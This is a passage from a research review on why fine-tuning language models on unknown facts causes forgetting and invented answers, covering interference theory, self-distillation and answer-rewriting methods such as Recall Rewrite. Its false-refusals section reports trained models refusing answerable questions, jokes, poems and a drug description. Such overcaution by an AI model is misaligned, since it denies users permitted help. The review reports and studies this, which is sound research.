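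Ghosal and colleagues' result may be compatible with the seemingly contrary finding by Gekhman and colleagues that training on maybe-known facts works better than training on highly known ones. Ghosal and colleagues compared halves of their data, and for PaLM 2-S, highly known and maybe-known facts together made up about half of all questions. If popularity is a fair guide to what a model knows, the half that gave Ghosal and colleagues better results included many maybe-known facts.

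### Newer models and written reasoning

The basic result has held up on other models. In *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall* (2024), LLaMA-7B did best after training on known facts, worse on a mixture and worst on unknown facts. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the loss of known facts in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) fine-tuned five models on varying amounts of data. Accuracy peaked at only 240 training examples, and with 1,920 examples it depended heavily on how well the model had known the training facts beforehand.

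Researchers who use real facts can only estimate what a model knows. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) controlled what the model knew by inventing 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. They gave the model repeated descriptions of 2,000 of these people in an extra round of pre-training. They used half of the 2,000 as known facts for fine-tuning and the other half for test questions. The model did not see the remaining 1,000 people until fine-tuning. They ran most of the experiments on a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters and repeated the main ones on three other models, the largest with 32 billion.

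When all the training facts of one type, such as universities, were unknown to the model and those of the other three types were known, accuracy on test questions about that type fell by more than half. It also fell on the other types and on real facts from Wikidata. Dang and colleagues then replaced only some facts of one type with unknown ones. When they kept the remaining known facts of that type in the training set, accuracy fell slowly until unknown facts were in the majority. When they removed those known facts, even a few unknown facts severely reduced accuracy. A data set with few unknown facts overall can therefore still be harmful if those facts are all of one kind, as a company's internal rules might be. Removing the known facts also left the model with fewer examples of that kind of question, which may explain part of the difference.

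The damage appeared after three epochs, so a short run is not always safe. Gekhman and colleagues had found unknown facts roughly neutral at five to ten epochs, but their training mixtures also included known examples of every type of question.

Dang and colleagues also trained models to write out a few steps before answering. For example, to say which field a person's subject belongs to, the model had to state that the person studied dentistry, that dentistry belongs to medicine, and that the answer is medicine. Training on people the model did not know in one such task lowered accuracy on that task by about 26%. It also lowered accuracy on simple factual questions, by more than it did on most of the other reasoning tasks. Writing out the steps did not prevent these drops because the model still had to recall a fact in the first step.

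These chains were short and fixed, with about two to five steps before the answer. The models copied them from training examples and had otherwise only been pre-trained. Kaplan and colleagues also used only non-reasoning models. A model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length might detect that it has no basis for an answer, or might generate several answers and compare them, but neither team tested such a model.

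Training on known facts can undo some of the damage, and the order of training seems to matter. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), fine-tuning a model on facts about new people quickly made it worse at recalling facts about people from pre-training, while it learned the new facts slowly. Mixing old facts into the new data only partly helped. Dang and colleagues trained a model on unknown facts of all four types and then on known facts, which made up 20% of the data. Its accuracy was close to that of a model trained only on known facts, and slightly higher on real facts from Wikidata. Training on the same examples in shuffled order gave worse results.

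## Why learning unknown facts leads to wrong answers

Fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know can make it forget answers it used to get right, or invent answers to questions it could never answer. These two problems may have different causes.

### Three explanations

Schulman's habit explanation is that the model learns to answer whether or not it knows the answer. If this habit also worsens its answers to questions whose answers it knows, training on unknown facts should do about the same harm whatever their topic.

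According to the capacity explanation, a network's limited number of weights can hold only so many facts, so new facts displace old ones when the network is nearly full. If this is right, the harm should grow with the number of new facts and affect old facts of every kind.

According to the interference explanation, learning new facts damages recall of old ones because a network stores many facts in the same weights. Changing the weights to store a fact about one town also changes the output for towns the network represents similarly. If so, new facts should harm recall of old facts about similar things, but new facts unlike anything the model knows should do little harm, however many there are.

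### Invented names and random identifiers

Kaplan and colleagues first repeated the experiment by Gekhman and colleagues in a simpler form. They trained a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on 8,000 questions it could reliably answer and 8,000 it could never answer. They then tested it on other questions it had reliably answered before this training. Accuracy peaked at 93% within the first two epochs, as the model learned the format of the task. It then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts, and levelled off once it had learned them. When they trained it without the unknown facts, accuracy stayed stable and ended at 96%.

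Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters ended at about 85% accuracy, compared with 95% to 97% without the unknown facts. Accuracy fell more on facts that a model knew less firmly. On maybe-known facts, the small model's accuracy fell from about 64% to 43%.

All three explanations fit these results, so Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each one a real country at random. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The questions and training procedure were otherwise the same, and the model learned all the new facts in both cases.

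Learning a million facts about places with invented names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points. Learning facts about random identifiers lowered it by 0 to 4 points, whether there were a thousand or a million of them. Replacing the countries in the answers with invented names or random labels made little difference. A million facts about places with invented names still lowered accuracy by 38 to 41 points, and a million about identifiers lowered it by about 4.

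The model evidently had room for a million more facts, which counts against the capacity explanation. The habit explanation also doesn't easily account for this result, because an answer about a random identifier is just as unfounded as one about Bergadena.

Kaplan and colleagues then made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces of each invented name with pieces of identifiers. Before any fine-tuning, they measured the cosine similarity between the model's internal representations of each kind of name and those of real cities. Cosine similarity is 1 for two lists of numbers that point in the same direction and 0 for two that are unrelated. They then trained the model on 10,000 facts for each kind of name.

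| Invented places | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on known facts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Names with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Names with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Full name-like places | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The loss rose steadily with the similarity, as the interference explanation predicts. These tests used only one kind of question, which country a place is in.

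### How Bergadena can change the answer about Milan

Kaplan and colleagues explain this pattern with an associative memory, a simple model of how a network stores facts. Each subject $x$ has a key $k_x$, the list of numbers that represents it inside the network. Each answer $y$ has a direction $u_y$. If $f(x)$ is the stored answer for $x$, the memory is the matrix

$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\,k_x^\top$$

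and the score of answer $y$ for subject $x$ is $s_y(x) = u_y^\top W k_x$. The network gives the answer with the highest score. If all the keys were perpendicular, each key would retrieve only its own answer. Real keys overlap, so each one also retrieves a little of the answers stored under the others.

Suppose the network now takes a training step on a new fact with subject $x_j$ and answer $a_j$. For an old subject $x_h$, the score of answer $y$ changes by

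$$\delta_y = \eta\,\langle u_y,\, u_{a_j} - \bar u_j\rangle \cdot \langle k_{x_j},\, k_{x_h}\rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\bar u_j$ is the average of the answer directions, weighted by the probability the model currently gives each answer for the new subject. The first product measures how much the step raises or lowers answer $y$. The second is the overlap between the two keys, which determines how much of that change carries over to the old subject.

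Suppose the new fact is that Bergadena is in Greece, and the model currently assigns Greece a probability of 0.1 and Italy 0.3. If keys and answer directions all have length 1 and the answer directions are perpendicular, the step raises Greece's score for Bergadena by $0.9\eta$ and lowers Italy's by $0.3\eta$, a relative change of $1.2\eta$. If the keys of Bergadena and Milan have an overlap of 0.7, Italy's lead over Greece for Milan shrinks by $0.7 \times 1.2\eta = 0.84\eta$. If Bergadena were replaced by an identifier whose key has an overlap of only 0.1 with Milan's, the lead would shrink by $0.12\eta$.

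The invented places belong to random countries, so these changes partly cancel. According to the theory, what remains after $M$ new facts depends on the sum of the squared overlaps, $S_h = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \langle k_{x_j}, k_{x_h}\rangle^2$. The old fact becomes more likely to be lost as

$$\frac{\eta\sqrt{S_h/d}}{m_h}$$

grows, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $m_h$ is the old answer's original lead over its closest rival. Facts that the model knew less firmly have a smaller lead, which would explain why they suffered more.

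The formula ranks the four kinds of place correctly, but it fails across data sets of different sizes if one uses the similarities in the table as overlaps. For a million identifiers with an average similarity of 0.45, $S_h$ would be at least 200,000 on average, while for 10,000 name-like places it can't exceed 10,000. The identifiers should therefore have done more harm, but they lowered the score by at most 4 points, and the names lowered it by 10.3. Kaplan and colleagues say their account predicts only which conditions do more harm, not how much, but here it gets the order wrong. Perhaps much of the 0.45 is common to anything that appears in that position in the question, and this common part does little lasting harm.

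### Facts that are hidden but not erased

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason why a common part might do little lasting damage. The researchers trained a network on biographies of invented people, then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers overlapped with those of only some of the original people. Recall of facts about the rest of the original people collapsed, partly recovered as fine-tuning continued, and then slowly declined.

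Their explanation splits each key into a part $\mu$ that all facts share and a part $e_i$ specific to one fact:

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

At the start of fine-tuning, the new facts change the network mainly through the shared part. This moves the representations of all the old facts in the same direction and favours the answers common among the new facts. The old facts are still stored, but their answers no longer score highest. The network also rescales each representation to a fixed size, so a large common shift shrinks the part that distinguishes one fact from another. Once the network has learned the new facts individually, the shift interferes with recalling them too, so training reverses it and many old answers return. Meanwhile, small changes through the specific parts accumulate and cause the slow decline.

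Palit and colleagues tested this on OLMo 2 1B, a pre-trained language model. Recall of old facts fell, then recovered when the new facts were about invented people with randomly assigned details, but not when they were about real products and their manufacturers. A product's type is a clue to its manufacturer (a car model suggests a carmaker), so the common shift keeps helping with the new facts and training does not reverse it. Removing a single direction from the change to each weight matrix restored most of the lost facts in both cases, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

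O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, also found traces of facts that a model could no longer use. They taught a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 20 invented facts one after another, repeating a single statement of each. In 54 cases the model later failed every question about a fact it had learned. In the median case, a sentence stating the fact kept 69% of the log-probability it had gained when the model learned the fact. Some of this remaining gain may not be specific to the fact, since training on later statements could make all such sentences more probable.

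The model answered 8% to 9% of questions about the original fact after learning ten more facts from one repeated statement each, but 44% to 48% after learning those ten from varied examples.

### Two remedies that test the mechanism

If storing new facts causes forgetting, preventing the model from storing them should protect the old ones, even if it trains on the same answers. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by training only some of the weights. In each layer of a language model, attention moves information between words, and a feed-forward network then processes each word separately. Feed-forward networks seem to hold much of a model's factual knowledge. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. "Part of feed-forward" means two of its three weight matrices.

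| Weights trained | Unknown training facts | Known training facts | Other known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 1.0 | 94.6 | 93.1 |
| Part of feed-forward | 24.2 | 97.7 | 88.3 |
| Feed-forward only | 94.1 | 99.7 | 78.2 |
| All | 94.6 | 99.0 | 78.0 |
| All, without unknown facts | – | 99.9 | 95.8 |

The more new facts the model learned, the more old ones it forgot. Training only the attention weights on the same 8,000 unfounded answers used for the other models caused almost no forgetting, so exposure to such answers isn't enough to cause it. But attention weights aren't inherently protective, since training all of them still caused forgetting in the two larger models. Kaplan and colleagues had to restrict training to a single attention matrix to prevent it.

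The other remedy lets the model learn the new facts. Self-distillation trains the model on the answers as usual but penalises it for moving away from an earlier copy of itself:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{snapshot}} \,\|\, \pi)$$

The snapshot comes from one epoch of training on known facts only, so it has learned the task but none of the new facts. With $\lambda = 1$, accuracy on the other known facts fell about 2 points from its peak instead of 15, and the model still learned 93.4% of the unknown facts. A snapshot taken before any fine-tuning worked less well, and so did later snapshots.

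Kaplan and colleagues also tried limiting how far the weights could move. The best of these methods left accuracy on the other known facts at 83.4%, compared with 90.8% for self-distillation and 78.0% for ordinary fine-tuning. This is because, in the associative memory, the size of a weight change doesn't depend on which old keys it overlaps with, so limiting the size doesn't specifically protect the facts most at risk. Self-distillation instead limits the changes in answer probabilities through which interference causes errors.

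Two further results with 10,000 name-like places agree with this. Penalising changes only to the 76 tokens to which the snapshot gave the highest probability worked about as well as the full penalty, while penalising changes to 76 random tokens gave no protection. Self-distillation also moved the internal representations of known places less, to an average cosine distance of about 0.05 from their original positions, compared with 0.11 after ordinary fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning on identifiers also gave 0.05.

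Self-distillation is a weaker test of the habit explanation. It penalizes any change in the model's answers, so it would suppress a new habit of guessing as well as interference.

### Ordinary instruction data

Most fine-tuning data does not consist of short factual questions, so Kaplan and colleagues trained the small Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of varied instructions and answers. They then tested it on 229 facts it had known well. For each of 200 instructions, they also had another language model compare its response with a reference response. The table shows how often this judge preferred the trained model's response after four of the five epochs, and how many facts the trained model recalled at the end.

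| Training | Preferred responses (%) | Facts recalled (%) | Change from start (points) | Change from peak (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8 | 82.0 | – | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.5 | 79.5 | −2.6 | −7.4 |
| Self-distillation | 52.3 | 85.2 | +3.1 | −1.7 |
| Attention only | 47.2 | 86.0 | +4.3 | −0.9 |

Ordinary fine-tuning improved recall at first and then reduced it, as in the simpler experiment, but the evidence is much weaker. The drop from the starting score was 2.6 points, or six questions. The 7.4-point drop is measured from the highest score in any of the runs, so it probably overstates the loss. Self-distillation ended 13 questions ahead of ordinary fine-tuning, which suggests that it helps but doesn't show precisely how much.

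### Which questions suffer

In experiments by Dang and colleagues on invented people, training on unknown birth years lowered accuracy on known birth years from 54.9% to 25.2%, but accuracy on death years, subjects of study and universities fell by at most 3.2 points. All the names were made in the same way, from an English first name and a Chinese surname, so similarity between names alone can't explain why birth years suffered most. The interference explanation fits this result only if the key represents the question as well as the name, which is how Palit and colleagues define it. The training set also contained known facts of the other three types, which probably helped to protect accuracy on those types.

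The drop in accuracy varied greatly between reasoning tasks, partly because some are easier to guess. When the model had to add ten years to a person's year of death, training it on that task with unknown people reduced accuracy from 67.7% to 9.1%. When it had to say which of two people died first, where a random guess would be right half the time, accuracy fell only from 91.4% to 84.9%.

Dang and colleagues also tested whether the harm spreads to questions with a similar meaning or similar wording. They trained a model on unknown people in one reasoning task and tested it on reworded versions and on different questions about the same kind of fact.

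| Test question | Words shared with the training question (%) | Average fall in accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Same question | 100 | 25.6 |
| Same meaning, similar wording | 97 | 18.8 |
| Different meaning, similar wording | 89 | 16.6 |
| Same meaning, different wording | 62 | 6.7 |
| Different meaning, different wording | 52 | 5.9 |

Training a model on whether unknown people were born in odd-numbered years lowers its accuracy more on a question about even-numbered years than on a formal paraphrase of the original question, because the even-year question is closer in wording to the original. Training on reasoning about unknown people also lowered accuracy more on simple factual questions than on most other reasoning tasks, because the simple questions shared more words with the training examples.

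Researchers disagree about which part of the network changes. Dang and colleagues found that models paid less attention to people's names after learning unknown facts, as Ghosal and colleagues had predicted in theory. Penalising changes in the output of the attention layers reduced the harm. But in *How do language models learn facts?*, attention hardly changed during fine-tuning on new people, and a small network with no attention layers showed the same rapid loss of old facts. The results may differ because the models in that experiment saw biographies in both pre-training and fine-tuning, whereas those of Dang and colleagues also had to learn a new question format.

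Ending training with known facts helped even with a type of fact that those examples did not include, which is harder to explain by interference alone. Dang and colleagues suggest that the examples teach the model to attend to names again. If so, part of the forgetting comes from a general habit of ignoring the name, which is a different habit from the one Schulman described.

### What the habit explanation still explains

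The experiment with random identifiers is strong evidence that a habit of answering does not by itself cause most forgetting. The model learned a million unfounded answers and kept nearly all its old answers. However, it might have learned to guess only about things that look like identifiers. A guessing habit that spreads only to similar questions would produce much the same pattern as interference.

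A more important limit is that Kaplan and colleagues measured only forgetting. A model that kept every fact it knew but began naming a country for every nonexistent town would still get a perfect score. Their results therefore provide almost no evidence about invention, the main subject of Schulman's conjecture.

The evidence favours the view that inventing answers is some form of habit. Kang and colleagues changed how a model responded to unfamiliar questions by changing only the answers to unfamiliar training questions. Later work shows that fine-tuning can also make a model less likely to refuse questions it can't answer. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a version of Llama 3.1 that had already learned to refuse some questions. After training on ordinary question answering, it refused far fewer questions with false premises. But a simple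 classifier could still identify the questions with no valid answer from the model's internal activity, and 60 steps of training on suitable refusals largely restored the earlier behaviour.

The classifier may have detected the odd premises rather than the model's ignorance, and the researchers did not compare training on known facts with training on unknown ones. *AbstentionBench* (2025) also lacks this comparison, though it reports that another model became much worse at declining questions with missing details during supervised fine-tuning. Models can also start inventing answers before any fine-tuning. In *How do language models learn facts?*, models became overconfident about people they had never seen as soon as they began to learn about the people in their training data.

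The associative memory could also produce a habit of answering, although Kaplan and colleagues don't apply it to this case. Suppose a model gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.5 for an unfamiliar place, and training then supplies a country. If the answer directions are perpendicular and have length 1, this update lowers the score of "I don't know" for every other place by $0.5\eta$ times the overlap between the two places' keys. The changes towards different countries partly cancel, but if the overlaps are positive, every new fact lowers the score of "I don't know". This effect weakens only as the probability of "I don't know" falls on the training questions. Even training on random identifiers, which have a similarity of 0.45 to real cities, might be enough to stop the model from abstaining.

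An experiment could separate the two explanations by measuring forgetting and invention in the same models. Researchers would start with a model that answers questions about some places correctly and responds "I don't know" to questions about others. They would train one copy on invented places with realistic names, another on random identifiers, and a third on the same number of places the original model already answers correctly. The answer would always be a country. To measure forgetting, they would test each copy on known places left out of this new training. To measure invention, they would test it on real places, invented names and identifiers absent from all its training data. The invention test could use existing measures of refusal, such as those *Stick to What You Know* (2026) uses after rewriting training answers.

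Under either explanation, the copy trained on identifiers should keep its old answers. If interference between similar names is the whole explanation, that copy should also still say "I don't know" about unfamiliar names. If a habit of answering explains the invented answers, it should start naming countries for places it has never heard of. If it names countries only for new identifiers, the habit exists but doesn't extend to place names. The copy trained on known places would show whether answering every question is enough to create the habit, or whether some of the answers have to be unfounded.

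Repeating the experiment with self-distillation would show whether this remedy for forgetting also keeps the model from making up answers. It may not, because the snapshot has already been trained for an epoch to answer every question.

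## Rewriting training answers to match what the model knows

Self-distillation from a snapshot and training only some layers both protect facts a model already knows while it trains on answers it has no basis for. Developers can also rewrite the answers to contain only facts the model knows. In *Stick to What You Know* (August 2026), a team at the language technology company AppTek calls this knowledge-aligned fine-tuning and compares four ways of doing it.

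The aim has a simple formal statement. Let $R$ be the training answer to a prompt $P$, and let $C(R \mid P)$ be the set of separate claims in it, leaving out whatever the prompt already supplies. Let $K$ be the set of claims that the base model (the model before fine-tuning) knows. The task is to replace every answer $R$ with an answer $R^*$ such that

$$C(R^* \mid P) \subseteq K$$

The set $C$ also includes knowledge that an answer relies on but doesn't contain. For example, writing a haiku requires knowing how many lines a haiku has. Since $K$ can't be observed directly, each method needs its own test of what the model knows.

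### One answer, four methods

One training prompt in the AppTek experiments is "what is dark matter". The human answer describes dark matter as a hypothetical form of matter that does not interact with the electromagnetic field and makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. The base model, Qwen 3 4B, gives a figure of 27%, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy.

FLAME, the oldest of the four methods, replaces the human answer when a prompt calls for facts. It shows the base model a few similar prompts with human answers, then uses the model's own answer for training. Other prompts, such as a request for a story, keep their human answers. The new answer about dark matter may well contain the wrong figure, which training would then reinforce.

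The idea came from a pilot experiment in *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024), which fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model once on biographies it had written itself and once on biographies it had written with the help of retrieved documents. The retrieval-assisted biographies were much more accurate, with 55% of claims correct instead of 39%. But the model trained on them was slightly less accurate, at 35.7% compared with 37.9%. The difference was much larger in preference training, which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely. Accuracy fell to 23.5% when the retrieval-assisted biographies were preferred over the model's own, and was 41.6% when both biographies were the model's own and the more accurate one was preferred.

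With a 70-billion-parameter model and varied instructions, FLAME raised accuracy on biographies from 44.7% to 49.5%. The average number of wrong claims per biography fell from 26.8 to 19.5, and the average number of correct claims fell from 21.1 to 19.9.

A base model's own answers are not reliable, however. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that when facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, a well-calibrated base model's error rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appeared only once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

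*Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) introduces UNIT<sub>cut</sub>, which keeps the human answer but removes the claims the model is least sure of. Another language model splits each answer into claims, and a program scores the base model's uncertainty about each claim from the probabilities the base model gives to the words. The method removes the most uncertain quarter of all claims and builds the new answers from the rest. The dark matter answer would lose its second sentence if the model gave "85%" a low enough probability. These scores also depend on phrasing, so a fact the model knows may look unknown if it is worded unusually. And the method removes a quarter of the claims however much the model knows.

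Evidence Rewrite, one of the AppTek team's own methods, starts with an answer from the base model, as FLAME does, and prompts the model to make that answer long and detailed. A program then looks up each claim in Wikipedia, and another language model writes a new answer from the claims that Wikipedia supports. This should remove the 27% figure, but it also loses any facts in the human answer that the base model didn't write.

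The team's other method, Recall Rewrite, tests whether the base model can recall each claim in the human answer:

1. A stronger language model splits the answer into claims and marks those that require knowledge.
2. For each of these claims it writes five differently worded questions.
3. The base model answers each question twice.
4. The stronger model judges whether each answer implies the claim, contradicts it or does neither.
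5. The stronger model rewrites the human answer without the claims that fail the test, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

Let $e_j$ and $d_j$ be the number of answers to question $j$ that imply and contradict the claim. The claim counts as known if

$$\big|\{j : e_j \ge 1\}\big| \ge 2 \quad \text{and} \quad \big|\{j : d_j \ge 1\}\big| \le 2$$

The model's answers to at least two of the five questions must imply the claim, because a single question might give the answer away. Up to two answers may contradict it, because a vague question can have several right answers. The test resembles SliCK but applies to single claims within a long answer.

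All ten answers about dark matter gave 27%, so the claim about 85% was deleted and only the first sentence of the human answer remained. The deleted claim was true but outside the model's knowledge. In another case, the base model attributed a lyric from the Beatles' "Dear Prudence" to U2 all ten times, so the training answer became "I cannot answer as I have insufficient information."

The test is sometimes wrong. One claim stated that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. The base model gave the right year in nine of ten answers but named the wrong city in response to three questions, so the claim failed. A nearly identical claim in the same answer passed. Overall, 79% of the claims that required knowledge passed, and 302 of 3,467 answers became refusals. The procedure cost about $44 in fees for the stronger model.

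### Fewer false claims, and many more refusals

The AppTek team trained Qwen 3 4B on each version of the answers and asked the models for biographies of 500 people. A program split each biography into claims and checked them against Wikipedia. The models also described 500 varied entities from a test called WildHalu, about half of which have no Wikipedia page. The factual score is the average share of supported claims per response, and a refusal counts as 100%.

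| Training answers | Biographies: refusals | Supported claims | Supported share of claims (%) | Factual score | WildHalu: refusals | Supported share of claims (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0 | 34.1 | 2 | 76.6 |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0 | 33.4 | 6 | 73.0 |
| UNIT<sub>cut</sub> | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1 | 43.1 | 0 | 81.2 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3 | 39.9 | 1 | 80.1 |
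| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2 | 76.4 | 55 | 84.2 |

The rise in the factual score from 34.1 to 76.4 is misleading because each refusal scores 100. Recall Rewrite refused 252 of the 500 requests, which accounts for 50.4 of its 76.4 points. In the 248 biographies it wrote, about 52% of the claims were supported on average.

Even the rise from 36.0% to 56.2% in the supported share depends partly on which people the model wrote about. For the same 248 people, the model trained on human answers averaged 14.7 true claims and 15.6 false ones, so about 49% of its claims were true. Recall Rewrite averaged 10.3 true and 8.0 false, or 56%. So about 8 of the 20 points gained came from better biographies, and the rest came from skipping people the base model knew little about. On WildHalu, where refusals were rarer, about 5 of the 8 points came from better answers.

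Recall Rewrite refused to write biographies of 252 people, which was usually sensible. The model trained on human answers wrote biographies of 248 of them, and in 224 of those, fewer than 40% of the claims were true. It described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer who had won a television talent show. Only the biography of the Brazilian president Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva was mostly right. In total, Recall Rewrite cut false claims from about 9,000 to 2,000 and halved the true ones.

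UNIT<sub>cut</sub> had a smaller effect, reducing false claims by about a third, to roughly 6,100, but it kept nearly the same number of true claims and did not increase refusals. FLAME did not help, and Liu, Jaakkola and colleagues (2024) also found no benefit from it in *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*. Accuracy on biographies was 30.3% with FLAME and 32.7% with ordinary fine-tuning. The gain originally reported for FLAME came from a model about ten times as large, which may have written better training answers.

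### Does the share of known claims matter?

The methods differ in more than the share of known claims in their training answers, so the AppTek team varied this share directly. They used the same prompts each time, with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. Of the claims that required knowledge, they kept only known ones, equal numbers of known and unknown ones, or only unknown ones.

| Known claims in training answers | Biographies: refusals | Supported claims | Supported share of claims (%) | WildHalu: refusals | Supported share of claims (%) |
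|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8 | 97 | 84.7 |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5 | 45 | 78.7 |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1 | 22 | 79.0 |

Removing all the unknown claims made a large difference, but going from half unknown to all unknown made almost none. If each unknown claim did similar harm, the bottom row should be clearly worse than the middle one. The bottom row even has a higher supported share than the model trained on the original human answers (36.0%), although about four fifths of the claims requiring knowledge in those answers were known. This could be because the original answers contained more claims each and almost no refusals. The answers in the bottom row were also the shortest, averaging 12.6 claims compared with 16.5 in the top row, because unknown claims are rarer.

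Refusals changed most, from 214 to 4, though all three models trained on the same number of refusal examples. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that such examples work only if they coincide with the model's own ignorance. The model in the top row trained on answers where it knew the facts and refusals where it mostly didn't. The models in the other rows also trained on confident answers about things they didn't know, so their ignorance no longer predicted a refusal.

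The number of refusals in the training data also matters. When the team applied the normal Recall Rewrite test but kept only 100 of the 302 refusals, the model refused 66 biographies instead of 252. The supported share fell from 56.2% to 43.9%, slightly below UNIT<sub>cut</sub>, with far fewer true claims. On WildHalu the share was still 82.8%. So for biographies, much of Recall Rewrite's advantage comes from its refusal examples, and less comes from deleting unknown claims from the other answers.

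### False refusals

A model that refuses more often will also refuse questions it could have answered. The AppTek team measured this with three sets of questions, half of them unanswerable because they rest on a false premise or mention something that doesn't exist. The percentages below are calculated from the precision and recall the team reported.

| Question set | Human answers: unanswerable refused | Human answers: answerable refused | Recall Rewrite: unanswerable refused | Recall Rewrite: answerable refused |
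|---|---|---|---|---|
| False premises | 57% | 12% | 64% | 23% |
| Invented concepts | 44% | 12% | 66% | 27% |
| Real questions with nouns replaced | 51% | 24% | 79% | 47% |

Recall Rewrite made the model much more inclined to refuse, and it refused more answerable questions as well as more unanswerable ones. The model also became somewhat better at telling the two apart. Overall accuracy, which counts both refusing an unanswerable question and attempting an answerable one as correct, fell from 72.6% to 70.8% on the first set and rose by 3 to 4 points on the other two.

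Some refusals had nothing to do with missing knowledge. On a test of following instructions, the model refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for jokes, poems and other creative writing. This probably comes from faults in the rewriting, where the stronger model replaced some answers with refusals for no good reason. It did this to a response to "Tell me a funny joke!" and to the answer to a logic puzzle about pizza, from which it had removed no claims. Nearly a third of the training refusals replaced answers that contained code. The AppTek team suggest forbidding a refusal when no claim has failed the test. On the instructions it didn't refuse, the model did as well as the one trained on human answers.

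On WildHalu, the Recall Rewrite model refused to describe Lovenox, a drug that prevents blood clots, though the model trained on human answers made 21 claims about it, all correct. The Recall Rewrite model also still invented details, such as light blue wings on Glaceon, a Pokémon without wings.

### Keeping the answer and adding a warning

A developer who wants informative answers may prefer to train the model to say how sure it is. Zhang, Diao and colleagues did this for short questions in *R-Tuning* (2023). The base model answered each training question once. Each training example then consisted of the correct answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model had been right or "I am unsure" if it had been wrong.

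The labels therefore reflect what this model knows. But R-Tuning keeps the correct answer in the training data even when the model doesn't know it. A single attempt is also a crude test, because a model that knows nothing would still get a quarter of four-option questions right, and R-Tuning would then train it to say it is sure of those answers.

After R-Tuning, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model refused 96% of a set of questions with false premises, compared with 6% after ordinary fine-tuning. That figure doesn't count refusals of questions the model could have answered, so a model that refused everything would score even higher. Average precision, a more informative measure, is high when the answers a model is most confident in are correct. R-Tuning improved it in 10 of 12 comparisons across three models. The largest gain was 17 points, but some were below one point, and a 7-billion-parameter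 model got worse on unfamiliar types of factual question.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a version that finds the uncertain questions without using the correct answers. They have the model answer each question ten times, then label the half of the questions with the most varied answers "unsure". This version did better than the original in 8 of 12 comparisons.

Long answers usually mix things the model knows with things it doesn't, so one label for the whole answer isn't very informative. Wu and colleagues' main proposal, UNIT, therefore leaves the human answer intact and adds a section at the end that lists the claims the model is uncertain about. In their experiments, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model for three epochs on long answers full of obscure facts. As they increased the amount of this data from a tenth of the collection to all of it, the share of true claims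 in the model's biographies fell from 56.5% to 50.2%. Removing the uncertain claims from the training answers made the model more truthful, but a language model judge told to ignore truthfulness found its answers less helpful, which shows why Wu and colleagues wanted to keep the full answers.

The added warnings did not significantly lower truthfulness or helpfulness, but they did not reliably mark false claims. UNIT scored between 50% and 55% on a measure that averages the share of false claims that get a warning and the share of true claims that don't. Random warnings would score 50%. Even the best possible cut-off on the uncertainty score would have reached only about 62%, so most of the problem is with the score itself. A model can assign low uncertainty to a false claim, as Qwen did with one about dark matter.

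### Teaching the facts first

Recall Rewrite fits the answers to the model's knowledge. Liu and colleagues do the reverse with a method called Prereq-Tune, which gives the model the missing facts before it learns to answer. It uses LoRA, a technique that leaves a model's weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones:

1. One set of extra weights trains on the facts that the training answers will need, in many different wordings.
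2. These weights stay fixed while a second set trains on the answers themselves.
3. The first set is then discarded, and the model runs with only the second.

In the second step, the model already has every fact it must state, so training never rewards guessing. This step is meant to teach the model to report what it has stored, in the hope that it will do the same with its original knowledge once the extra facts are gone.

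To strengthen this behavior, Liu and colleagues invented people and made several versions of the facts about each. One version might contain only a person's year of birth and another only her birthplace. The prompt for her biography was always the same, so the second set of weights could produce the right answer only by using the facts in the current version.

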